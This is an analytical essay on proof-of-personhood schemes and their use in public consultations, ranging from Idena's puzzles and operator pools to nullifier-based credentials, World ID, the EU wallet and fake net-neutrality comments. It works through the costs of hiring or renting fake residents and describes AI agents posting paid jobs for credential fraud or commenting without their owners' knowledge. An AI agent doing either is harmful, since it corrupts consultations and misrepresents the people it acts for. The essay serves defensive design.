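Meeting by video saves people the journey. BrightID, an app that checks whether users are unique, held "connection parties", group video calls where newcomers link their accounts to other users. BrightID uses those links in a network ranking like SybilRank's. But the calls happen at different times, so one person can join two of them under different names unless somebody recognises their face.

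Proof of Humanity keeps a register of people instead. An applicant submits a video of themselves, pays a deposit and finds at least one registered person to vouch for them. For several days, any registered person can challenge the application before an online court called Kleros. A successful challenger wins the deposit. If no challenge succeeds, the applicant joins the register and gets the deposit back, so someone whose fake goes undetected loses only the use of that money for a few days. The deposit mainly gives other people a reason to look for fakes.

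Challengers have accused people of running several accounts. In one Kleros case, a document about a registered profile is titled "Sock Puppeteer". Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman cite the case in *Compressed to 0* as evidence that Proof of Humanity has been "riddled with exploits", though a single accusation is weak evidence for that. They also warn that deepfakes threaten any check in which members judge one another's videos. A challenger can catch someone who registers twice by finding the same face in an older video, but a generated face would have no earlier match. The scheme also excludes people who can't spare the deposit or don't want to post a video of their face.

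### Idena's two-minute test

Idena, which *Compressed to 0* examines in detail, is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched in August 2019 and aimed to give every person one account, one vote and an equal income. Newcomers needed an invitation, but they did not have to show their faces or attend meetings. The network passed 6,000 accounts within 18 months and peaked at 15,778 in April 2022.

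All members went online at 13:30 Universal Time every one to three weeks and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles called flips. A flip shows the same four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. In one example, somebody takes flour, mixes a dough, fries it and ends up with pancakes. Members made the flips themselves from pairs of random words. After the timed part, they voted on which answers were right.

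A member could earn money after one successful session and vote after two. After four, the member could reach the highest status, "human", which required 92% correct answers on at least 24 puzzles. Members who kept missing sessions lost their accounts. An attacker with ten accounts would therefore repeatedly need ten people at the same time. Ohlhaver and colleagues think, based on anecdotes, that a few quick solvers managed two accounts and very few managed three.

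According to an article on CoinDesk, people expected Idena's puzzles to stop machines because humans made them and solving them took common sense. The article contrasts them with CAPTCHAs, websites' usual tests for bots, which are generated by a program and so can eventually be solved by another program. But a program that learns from enough human pictures and stories can pick up much of the same common sense.

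### What AI did to the puzzles

Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025), in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, tested AI models on 11,674 of Idena's puzzles. People had answered 95.3% correctly. The best single model reached 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models reached 85.2%. Idena's pass marks were 75% for a "verified" account and 92% for a "human" one. The last two columns below give the chance of meeting each mark at these scores, assuming the puzzles are independent.

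| Solver | Correct per puzzle | Reaches 75% over 12 puzzles | Reaches 92% over 24 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 7% | about 1 in 670,000 |
| Best single model | 77.9% | 74% | 2% |
| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 91% | 11% |
| Average person | 95.3% | 99.8% | 69% |

Even these models would usually have earned verified status, which was enough to vote. Most of them fall short of the stricter mark, but so do nearly a third of ordinary people on their first 24 puzzles, though people can improve their score in later sessions.

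The puzzles came from Idena's early sessions, before it added visual noise in August 2022 to make them harder for image-recognition software. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones understand images much better. Anyone designing a scheme today should assume that a program can pass.

### Who held the keys

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating fake accounts on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. Two of those colleagues have an interest in saying that the test worked, because Nikulin founded Idena and both he and Berman own its tokens. But they have no such interest in their main finding, that the test did not keep Idena equal.

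Idena's transactions are public, and within 18 months many accounts were sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. This suggested that somebody other than the puzzle solvers held the accounts' secret keys, which give control of the money. Modified versions of Idena's software then appeared, which hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 people who took the test for pay or recruited others to take it.

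Idena had tried to prevent the sale of accounts by locking 20% of each account's earnings and closing the account if its holder withdrew that money. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could withdraw the money straight after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. The operators avoided this problem by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per session for at most half an hour's work, while typical hourly pay was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part.

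In March 2021, Idena allowed accounts to join public pools in which one operator's computer did the technical work for everyone. This brought hidden groups into the open, as intended, but it also made large groups cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27% of the network, and pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or closed together, and for operators who collected money that members had earned before joining. All 31 showed signs that the operator held the members' keys, though the evidence was mixed for two. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools counted as 23 entities.

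| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 23 entities (under 0.6% of all distinct entities) | at least 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest of these | about 19% | about 24% |

The share of accounts may be an underestimate, because the study left out 84 smaller pools that held 21.5% of accounts. Their members had low balances, which suggests that operators were cashing out there too.

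The payments show that operators held the keys, but they don't show what the members had agreed to. Some members may have knowingly given up control to avoid the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt this because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from its customers, though satisfied customers would not have complained. Better evidence against it comes from the operators in Russia and Indonesia, who ran about 14% of accounts and said they paid people to take the test. Either way, one operator could decide what hundreds of accounts submitted to a public consultation.

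### Distinct people, one decision

Idena could show that its accounts mostly belonged to different people, but not that those people made their own choices. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore separate keeping out bots from keeping out people who act like bots. The second is much harder to define. Somebody who signs a campaign group's letter because they agree with it has made a choice, even if 10,000 others signed the same text, but somebody who solves puzzles for a wage and never sees the account has not. In both cases, the record shows a distinct person and an opinion that somebody else wrote.

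In December 2020, Idena began putting notices on the test pages to warn hired solvers. The pools kept growing, and Idena dropped the notices in August 2022. Some solvers may not have understood the notices, and others needed the pay.

Discounting the pools' votes worked better. Idena gave each pool one vote regardless of its size, so in May 2022 the pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes. Accounts outside pools made up 27% of accounts and had 89% of votes. But operators joined pools voluntarily because they cared more about the income than the votes. In a consultation, an operator would want influence, and so would keep the accounts apart and make them look independent.

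In May 2022, Idena made rewards depend on how much money an account kept locked up. Rewards grew more slowly than the locked sum, which limited the advantage of large savings. Operators who cashed out at once earned less, and two of the three largest groups later closed. But Idena also gave up its goal of an equal income for everybody, because members with more money now earned more.

For voting in general, Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest giving more prominence to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. To reward honest and informed answers, they would add peer prediction, which scores each person's answers by comparing them with other people's. They also prefer many overlapping communities, each with its own way of recognising members, to a single worldwide register. They leave the details for later work.

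These remedies have problems. They require somebody to know who usually agrees with whom, and the authors themselves warn against surveillance. Neighbours on a polluted street may all agree because the same smoke reaches their homes, and a rule that discounts agreement would give their views less weight. An operator with hundreds of accounts could also evade such a rule by having them disagree about everything except the proposal the operator profits from.

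### Credentials a buyer can't check

In *Beyond voting*, a 2025 talk that presents Idena as a warning, Ford proposes letting people who sell their votes cheat the buyer, instead of trying to find the sellers. An attendee at a pseudonym party would receive only a short-term ticket, then exchange it in a supervised privacy booth for one real credential and several fakes. The credentials look alike, only the attendee knows which is real, and votes cast with a fake don't count. In Ford's 2020 version, people leave recording devices outside, so they can't prove to a buyer whether the credential they handed over is real.

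If people would attend a two-hour meeting for $40, the hypothetical developer who needed 500 fake residents to win $40,000 could hire 500 of them. With another $1.30 for each account and its AI agent, the total would be $20,650, leaving a profit of $19,350. But if half the hired people handed over a fake credential, the developer would have to hire 1,000, and the cost would rise to $41,300, more than the developer stood to win.

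The booth helps people who want to use their own vote, but it does much less when someone doesn't care about the rezoning and is happy to give the buyer what they paid for. Ford also considers a person whose abusive partner waits outside. That person could use the real credential in the booth to delegate their vote to somebody they trust, then throw the credential away and leave with a fake.

### What a ticket would cost a city

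A city could use a simpler version for a single consultation and give everyone who attends a meeting one anonymous ticket to comment online. If a hall for 300 people costs $480 and six staff work three hours at $40 an hour, the meeting would cost $1,200, or $4 a ticket. To give out 20,000 tickets, about the number of emails the South Coast air district received, the city would need 67 such meetings, about 400 staff and roughly $80,000. All the halls would have to close their doors at the same time. If staff marked fingers with indelible ink, as election officials in India do, the city could hold the meetings on different days.

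The software would cost extra. Encointer estimated in 2026 that its basic infrastructure cost $1,500 a month, or about $10 for each of the 149 accounts active that February. Most of this would probably not rise much with more users, so a larger scheme could cost less per person. Encointer had also spent about 1.8 million Swiss francs by August 2023, mostly on developing its software and building up the Zurich community, so a city would do better to adapt an existing system than to build its own.

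Attending would cost residents more than running the meeting would cost the city. At $20 an hour, two hours of a resident's time is worth $40, before travel. Like the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, this cost would discourage people with a mild objection, while a group with a strong interest could organise buses. The ticket also shows that its holder is one person but not that they live in the city. To keep out visitors, staff would have to check addresses, which would end the anonymity, or let neighbours vouch for one another as Minnesota does.

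Ford lists prisoners, people with limited mobility and people who have to work at that hour among those who could not attend. A city would also miss carers and people in hospital. He suggests varying the times of successive parties, but a two-month consultation may have room for only one or two. He also suggests letting absent people prove where they were through location tracking and witnesses, but a night-shift nurse would then have to give up more privacy than someone who could attend. A city could avoid this by accepting every comment and publishing separate totals for people with and without tickets.

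## Personhood credentials from biometrics and state identity

A night-shift nurse who can't attend a meeting could instead prove once, at a time that suits her, that she is one person, and use that proof in every later consultation. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a group of 32 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups, propose a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government or a charity, checks each person and gives them a digital credential. The scheme has two requirements:

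- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer checks again that the original holder still has it.
- The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

This is close to the certifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted in 2001. Adler and colleagues leave open who should issue credentials and disagree among themselves about whether issuers should rely on state documents, biometrics or vouching.

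### One person, two consultations

Suppose the nurse, Ines, enrols with her passport. The issuer checks that the passport is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before. Her phone then creates a matching private and public key. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. The issuer can mark the passport as used without recording which key belongs to it. It also has to keep enrolment times off the list, or the time of her appointment would reveal which key is hers.

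Ines now wants to comment on a rule about gas heaters and on a rezoning. For each consultation, her phone computes a nullifier from her private key and the consultation's name. Adler and colleagues don't prescribe a formula, but one common method is

nullifier = (consultation's number)^(private key) mod 23

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Real systems use far larger numbers. Suppose that the heater rule has the number 5 and the rezoning has the number 7.

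| | Private key | Nullifier for the heater rule | Nullifier for the rezoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Tom | 9 | 11 | 15 |

If Ines comments on the heater rule again, her phone has to produce 8 again, and the agency rejects the second comment. The city that runs the rezoning sees only 4. With numbers this small, the agency and the city could try all 22 possible keys and find that key 6 produces both nullifiers, but a real system has far too many keys to try.

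Ines could still cheat by making up a nullifier, so her phone also has to show that 8 came from a real key. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing what it rests on. A classic version, which the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989, works like this:

1. The phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends the agency 5³ mod 23, which is 10.
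2. The agency replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The phone answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
4. The agency checks that 5¹⁵ and 10 × 8² leave the same remainder. Both leave 19.

Somebody without the key could guess one challenge and prepare an answer to it, but would fail if the agency sent a different one. The agency can't work out the key from the answer 15 because it doesn't know the random number 3. An extended version of the proof also shows that the private key matches one of the public keys on the issuer's list, without revealing which. In practice, the phone usually calculates the challenge from the text of the comment, so nobody can attach Ines's proof to a different text.

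The proof hides Ines only among the other people on the list. If forty people in a village have credentials, the agency knows that one of those forty wrote the comment. What she writes can narrow the group further, for example if she mentions her night shifts at the local hospital.

### Why one credential per issuer is not one per person

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that people can choose whom to trust and anyone rejected by one issuer can try another. A single issuer could dictate terms to everyone and would hold sensitive records about the whole population. But with several issuers, Ines could get a credential from each and comment once with each.

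If the city accepted one issuer, the developer who needs 500 fake residents to win $40,000 would have to find 500 real people, the same as under Canada's limit of one vouch per voter. If it accepted three, 167 people would be enough because each could appear three times, and the developer could pay each about $235 instead of $78.70. Adler and colleagues accept this because a person who can appear three times does much less damage than one who can appear 10,000 times. That is reasonable for a social network, but a consultation that publishes how many people support each side would do better to accept one issuer or to count the comments from each issuer separately.

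### What the mathematics guarantees

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives such schemes a formal basis and combines two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that someone is unique and can also cover attributes such as age. People issue one another relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world dealings. These are a private form of the vouches in a web of trust.

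The framework defines security through "ideal functionalities", which describe what an imaginary, perfectly honest go-between would do, such as accept one account per person and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers then prove that a real protocol gives an attacker no more power than the go-between would. Choudhuri and colleagues define three properties this way and give efficient protocols that achieve them. They are Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood (someone's attributes really belong to them) and unlinkability across contexts.

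These guarantees apply only after enrolment, so if a trusted authority gives one person two credentials, the protocol will count that person as two people. The mathematics also cannot show whether Ines or somebody who bought her phone is using her key.

### Iris scans and World ID

World ID is the largest scheme of this kind. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, uses a spherical camera called the Orb to photograph people's irises and turn the pattern into a code. If the code doesn't match an earlier one, the person gets a World ID, which they can use through a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier. Sam Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, and an employee of Tools for Humanity advised them. *Personhood credentials* states that it endorses no particular system.

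World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By 2026 it had verified about 18 million people by its own count, cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). That is about one person in 450 worldwide. If they were spread evenly, fewer than 40,000 of the South Coast air district's 17 million residents would be verified.

Nearly everybody has an iris to scan, so biometrics can reach people who have no documents. However, checking for duplicates gets harder as the scheme grows, because the software has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If the chance of wrongly matching two people is *f* and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly turning a newcomer away is

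1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With 18 million people enrolled and *f* at one in a billion, that is 1.8%. With *f* at one in a trillion, it is about one in 55,000. Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy can also differ between demographic groups, so some groups may face most of the errors.

Several governments have restricted World:

| Who acted | When | What they ordered | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection authority | March 2024 | Stop collecting data for up to three months | Complaints about scans of minors, poor information and no way to withdraw consent |
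| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | May 2024 | Stop scanning faces and irises | World collected more data than it needed and kept some for up to ten years |
| Bavaria's data protection authority | December 2024 | Set up a proper way to delete data, and delete some of it | Weak legal basis for some processing |
| Brazil's data protection authority | January 2025 | Stop paying people for scans | Payment can undermine free consent |
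| Kenya's High Court | May 2025 | Delete Kenyans' biometric data | No adequate impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment |

The Spanish order was temporary, but Tools for Humanity then promised to stay out of Spain until the end of 2024 or until the Bavarian authority finished its investigation. World appealed the Bavarian decision. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments had lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

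The dispute over deletion is hard to resolve because deleting iris codes undermines the one-per-person rule. If World deletes the code of somebody who leaves, that person can get a second World ID, but if it keeps the code, it holds biometric data about somebody who has withdrawn consent. World has responded by splitting each code into shares held by different organisations, none of which can read the code alone. This protects people if one organisation loses its data, but World can still recognise somebody who asked to be forgotten.

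Burt (2026) reports in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* that the identity company Yoti is leaving Spain while it appeals a €950,000 fine from the same regulator. If a city accepted credentials from only one private issuer, that issuer could leave the country halfway through a consultation.

### The European wallet and its deadline

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents. The wallet contains a signed record of the holder's identity, which each country must make unique to one person. If a site asks the wallet to prove only that it holds such a record, the site learns that its user is human, as a European Commission discussion paper points out.

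The deadline is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet by mid-September. Romania had launched one called ROWallet, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026), and Euronews' *Affideresti tutta la tua identità digitale a un'unica app?* (2026) puts Italy among the countries furthest ahead. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said in December that practically no country would be ready. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) also reports him saying that the Commission was still working on certification requirements and that people won't have to use the wallet.

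Even a finished wallet wouldn't yet let a city count each person once. Porcelli goes through the details, which leave the city three poor options:

- It could ask everyone for the signed record. The record looks the same each time, so the city could spot duplicates, but it could also link a person's comments across consultations.
- Wallets could hold many copies of the record and show each only once. The city could then no longer link comments, but it couldn't spot duplicates either.
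- It could use the pseudonym that the wallet creates for each service. But the current design lets users delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so a resident could comment, delete and comment again.

A pseudonym that people can't replace would solve the problem, and the Commission has discussed one as a defence against troll farms. It is a written requirement, but no wallet supports it yet.

### What the Clear Human Web adds

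Porcelli proposes the Clear Human Web as a way for ordinary websites to use the wallets in the meantime. Sites that request data directly from a wallet have to register with the authorities, which would be burdensome for every blog and forum. Under Porcelli's proposal, only an issuer registers. Ines's wallet shows the issuer her record, and the issuer signs a fixed number of random tokens for her browser. The browser uses one token each time it opens a session on a site that asks for proof that a visitor is a person.

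The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, using a method called a blind signature. It's like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so the signature comes through onto a sheet the signer never sees. When Ines spends a token, the site can check the signature, but the issuer couldn't recognise the token even if the site shared it. Tokens expire when the issuer changes its signing key at the end of each period.

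If a site accepts several issuers and issuer *i* hands out *k*ᵢ tokens per period, a person can open at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₘ

sessions on that site, provided that the issuers are honest and the person enrols only once with each. Today's wallets don't enforce the second condition, because people can change pseudonyms, and one person may have more than one wallet.

This helps keep out programs that have no person behind them, but it doesn't suit a consultation. If an issuer gives Ines 30 tokens a month so that she can read freely, she can open 30 sessions on the city's site, and the city can't tell that they all belong to her. Porcelli says comments and votes instead need a pseudonym that stays the same on one site and can't be linked to the person's pseudonyms on other sites, like the nullifier in Ines's example. For consultations, the proposal is therefore useful mainly for identifying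 what the wallets still lack: a proof that reveals none of the holder's details, and a pseudonym the holder can't replace.

### States that already identify people online

Estonians can sign contracts with their national identity card, and since 2005 they have been able to vote online with it. But Adler and colleagues point out that the card is not meant to hide who is using it. Estonia's voting system separates names from votes only after the votes arrive. A city that relied on such a card for public comments would have to promise to separate names from comments in the same way, and residents would have to trust it to do so.

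The Canadian province of British Columbia comes closer to the proposal with its Person Credential, which Adler and colleagues call a particularly relevant example. India's biometric system, Aadhaar, shows how much an issuer can control where people use an identity. Private companies must apply to the government before checking people's Aadhaar numbers, and the Supreme Court has barred banks from requiring the number to open an account.

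| | World ID | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A private operator | Each member state |
| How it finds duplicates | Compares irises | Uses the state's own records |
| Reach in 2026 | About 18 million people | Wallets in three of 27 countries by September |
| Limits a person to one account on a site | Yes, with a nullifier | Not yet |
| Who can't use it | People who live far from an Orb or refuse a scan | People outside the EU or without a suitable phone |

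### Credentials for sale or rent

A credential can pass from its owner to someone else, as the managed accounts on Idena showed. Press reports in May 2023 described sellers in China offering verified World accounts for about $30. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents post paid jobs for people, some of which involve credential fraud or getting past identity checks. The median payment was $25. At that price the developer could rent 500 credentials for $12,500, spend $650 on accounts and agents, and keep a profit of $26,850. AI agents could also do the recruiting by posting the jobs.

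Adler and colleagues answer that each credential can be used only a limited number of times per site. Without that limit, they expect "authentication farms", where people verify one account after another and hand them to bots, much as workers have long solved CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. With a limit of one, as Porcelli puts it, people have nothing to sell but themselves. The limit forces the developer to deal with 500 people instead of one, but it does little to raise the price each person asks.

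Other measures try to make selling riskier or the purchase less valuable:

- *Expiry.* A buyer has to return to the seller when the credential runs out. This matters for long campaigns, but much less for a consultation that lasts two months.
- *Face checks.* World can ask a user to match their face to the picture taken at enrolment, which stays on the phone. This stops somebody who has bought an account outright, though a seller can still show their face for a fee.
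- *Betrayal.* Porcelli mentions designs on paper in which a buyer can steal the seller's secret during the sale. If the same secret also protected the seller's bank account, $25 would be a poor price for it. But the design would also raise the stakes for honest people who lose a phone.
- *Second thoughts.* Estonia lets people vote online as often as they like and counts only the last vote, and a paper vote overrides an online one. A city could let a later comment replace an earlier one with the same nullifier, so a buyer couldn't be sure that a purchased comment would stay. Like Ford's fake credentials, this does more for people under pressure than it does to stop willing sellers.

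A face check at the moment of commenting is probably the most effective of these, because the developer would then need 500 people available at the right time. But it requires keeping everyone's face on file, at least on their own phone.

### Forged documents and stolen names

DiResta noted that AI can forge the photos of documents that many online checks require. Adler and colleagues add that fraudsters can buy real photos of people holding up their passports. Live video calls no longer solve the problem, since software can change a face during a call.

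Most modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed. A credential issuer who reads the chip and checks the signature doesn't have to judge whether a picture of the passport looks genuine. Most American driver's licences lack a chip, so a credential issuer would have to see them in person or rely on a photo of the licence, which can be faked.

Checking that a passport's chip is genuine doesn't stop someone from enrolling with a stolen passport. If a thief enrols with Ines's passport, she finds out when the issuer turns her away as a duplicate. If the issuer protects privacy by keeping no link between passports and keys, it can't tell which key to cancel, and the thief can use the credential until it expires. Issuers can reduce this risk by comparing the applicant's face with the picture on the chip, ideally in person.

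To guard against forged credentials, Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to break advanced cryptography. That assumption holds only as long as nobody finds a quicker way to solve the mathematical problems behind the cryptography. An issuer should therefore be able to switch to a new algorithm and replace every credential quickly, which is easier if credentials expire often.

### A dishonest or frightened issuer

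An issuer who wanted to sway the rezoning could add 500 invented people to its list, and the city would accept them as real because their proofs would look valid. The city could compare the length of the list with the population, as attendees at Ford's pseudonym parties compare the token list with the crowd, but it would not notice 500 extra keys among a million.

Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits and published software. Porcelli relies on a public list of accepted issuers. An issuer caught cheating is removed from the list, and the tokens it signed lose their value. That works against an issuer who cheats on a large scale for months, but a small fraud that decides one consultation may come to light only after the vote. Porcelli also leaves open who should keep the list and how quickly they should remove a bad issuer.

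Governments can also pressure issuers or act as issuers. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, ban the scanning devices, or cancel a critic's identity record. In the Clear Human Web, a person whose record is cancelled gets no new tokens but can use existing ones until the period ends. An issuer could also try to mark one person's tokens by signing them with a special key. To prevent this, Porcelli would have browsers accept only the keys on the public list. Having several independent issuers protects people from a hostile state better than any of these rules, but it also lets each person comment more than once.

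### Lost phones and expired keys

If Ines drops her phone in a lake, the issuer has to decide whether to give her a new credential. The more strictly it protects her privacy, the harder this becomes, because it doesn't know which of the keys on its list was hers. Adler and colleagues mention backup codes, security questions and hardware tokens as ways to recover a credential. They also suggest that issuers could let credentials expire after a short time, so that she would only have to wait for the old one to expire. She could also go to another issuer.

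A careless recovery process breaks the limit of one credential per person. If anybody can report a lost phone and receive a new key while the old one still works, the developer could tell each hired resident to do so. Expiry can cause the same problem, because the formula in Ines's example gives a new nullifier for each new key. If credentials lasted a month and every renewal brought a new key, she could comment two or three times on a rule that was open for two months.

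An issuer can avoid this by giving people credentials that last at least as long as the consultation, or by calculating the nullifier from something that stays the same at renewal. The city could also accept only keys that were on the list when the consultation opened, but this would exclude newcomers and anyone who had since replaced their phone. None of these options is difficult, but the city has to agree on one with the issuer before the first comment arrives.

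### People without papers or a phone

About 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees often struggle to get documents or keep them valid. Others lose access when they change their name, citizenship or country. The Clear Human Web excludes anyone who lives outside the EU or lacks a device that can run the wallet.

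Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential could be easier to obtain than existing digital identities, for example if a charity issued it to anyone who gave a fingerprint or was vouched for by people who know them. They also recommend that services keep the credential optional and ask for it only for extra features. In a consultation, everyone could then still comment, but verified comments might be counted separately.

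An optional check can still shut people out if officials take unverified comments less seriously. Adler and colleagues warn that people might start to dismiss unverified statements as disinformation. Those most at risk of being ignored would be people who are homeless, undocumented or very old, whom a consultation on housing might particularly need to hear. A city could lower the risk by staffing a library desk where people without a phone can get a paper code after a short interview. But the interviewer would then decide who is real, and could be bribed like the care-home worker.

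### What an observer can still learn

A city can't learn who Ines is from the credential, but it might from other traces. It can still record her network address and browser details, which reveal a good deal about her. If she fetches a token from an issuer at 21:04 and a comment arrives at 21:05, the issuer and the city can compare records and make a good guess that she wrote it. Porcelli suggests fetching tokens in advance and browsing through Tor, a network that hides people's addresses, but few residents use it.

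The token also shows which issuer signed it. In Europe, where issuers may be national, that could reveal the holder's country. A state that runs the issuer or gets its records learns who holds credentials and how often they renew them, even though it can't see what holders read or write.

Adler and colleagues also worry about fraud, such as a dishonest site that tells visitors to "renew" a credential and asks for a photo of their passport. Some people will stay silent because they don't believe the system is anonymous, even if its anonymity is mathematically proven. This matters especially for public bodies, since some countries, including the United States, legally protect anonymous speech. A city can help by asking only for the proof and the comment, and by not keeping network addresses.

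### When an agent files the comment

Ines could also give an AI agent permission to use her credential. Suppose she tells it to comment on any local rule that affects hospital workers. The agent finds the rezoning, writes a comment and submits it with a valid proof and nullifier. The comment looks the same to the city as one she typed herself. The proof and nullifier show that one person on the issuer's list allowed somebody or something to use their key, and that this key has not commented on the rezoning before. They don't show that Ines has read the comment, agrees with it or even knows that the rezoning exists.

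Adler and colleagues see delegation to agents as one of the main uses of credentials. With credentials, a site can distinguish an agent that works for a real person from one whose supposed owner does not exist. If an agent misbehaves, the site can suspend its owner's pseudonym, which also shuts out any other agents that person runs there. Porcelli goes further and allows programs to use a person's tokens, because the person's quota limits what the programs can do.

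That is a good answer for counting people, since Ines's agent uses up her one comment and can't pass as fifty residents. It is much less helpful for a city that wants to know what residents think, because the nullifier is the same whether the agent follows Ines's wishes or, in DiResta's terms, acts instead of her.

Credentials also don't limit how many consultations one person's agent responds to. Because uses of a credential in different consultations can't be linked, nobody can tell that Ines's agent has responded to forty this month. If one in twenty of the South Coast air district's 17 million residents had such an agent, a single rule could attract 850,000 comments. The district would struggle to read them all, even though each came from a distinct, verified person.

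Some companies and standards groups are now working on ways to tie agents to people. World has launched tools for banks that combine a check that a live person is present, a cryptographic credential and verification of AI agents, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Other designs give a site different information:

| Method | What the city learns | What it still doesn't know |
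|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a personhood credential | One person is behind the comment | Who it is, and whether they have read it |
| Agent signs its requests (Web Bot Auth) | Who operates the software | Whether it works for anyone |
| Owner authorises the agent through a login system | Whose agent it is, and what it may do | Whether its owner has read the comment |

The login method extends the standards behind "sign in with" buttons and lets Ines limit what her agent can do. She could allow it to draft comments but not submit them, or have its permission expire after a week. But she has to tell the city who she is, and so loses the anonymity that the personhood credential was meant to protect.

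A city that wants more than a count of participants could ask people to personally approve each comment they submit. The phone would show the final text, check the holder's face or fingerprint, and only then compute the proof, which is already tied to the text. That would stop an agent from commenting without its owner's knowledge. But people who approve payments and cookie notices without reading them would probably approve a long zoning comment the same way, and a resident paid $25 would approve whatever text arrived. The city could also contact a random sample of commenters through their pseudonyms, with a short question about what they had asked for and why. An agent could answer that too, unless the city asked for replies by phone call or in person.

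## Public comments: how the floods were made

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, let anybody comment on it, and answer the important points when it issues the final text. Lawyers call this notice and comment, and many state and local bodies have their own versions. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the federal process, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One new argument should count for more than 10,000 copies of the same letter. But reporters quote the totals and elected board members notice a full inbox, so campaigns pay for volume.

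The recorded floods mostly used simpler methods than an AI agent with its owner's credential. The people behind them copied names, sent form letters and, on one website, could type a number into a box.

### Eighteen million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing content or charging to prioritise it. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

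| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hired for a broadband industry campaign | over 8.5 million | For | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | Against | Invented, many with foreign addresses |

The remaining comments, roughly 4 million, may have come from real, consenting people. The two sides had similar numbers of fake comments, 8.5 million and 9.3 million, though nobody had planned this.

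An industry group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain of contractors, in which the group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. BuzzFeed News had earlier identified that firm as LCX Digital. LCX promised to place advertisements and collect people's consent, then reported that 1.5 million people had signed up. But it had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from records that had been stolen and posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest from a list it had supplied for another FCC proceeding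 a year earlier.

Most of the other firms faked consent too. The figures below come from Insurance Journal (2023), and the last column is each payment divided by the number of fakes.

| Firm | Fakes supplied for the FCC campaign | Paid in settlements | Per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | about 5.4 million | over $4.4 million | 82 cents |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
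| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

Ifficient passed on fakes from firms it had hired, so the rows may overlap. The last column overstates the penalty per fake, because most of these firms had faked other campaigns as well. LCX had made up consent for about 900,000 comments to two federal environmental and energy agencies. At 2 cents a fake, a settlement is a small business expense. The first settlements came four years after the comments. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so they paid no penalty, although their campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

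The main example in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, is the FCC's Restoring Internet Freedom proceeding. Only about 6% of the comments were unique, and about a third of all comments came from disposable email domains. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

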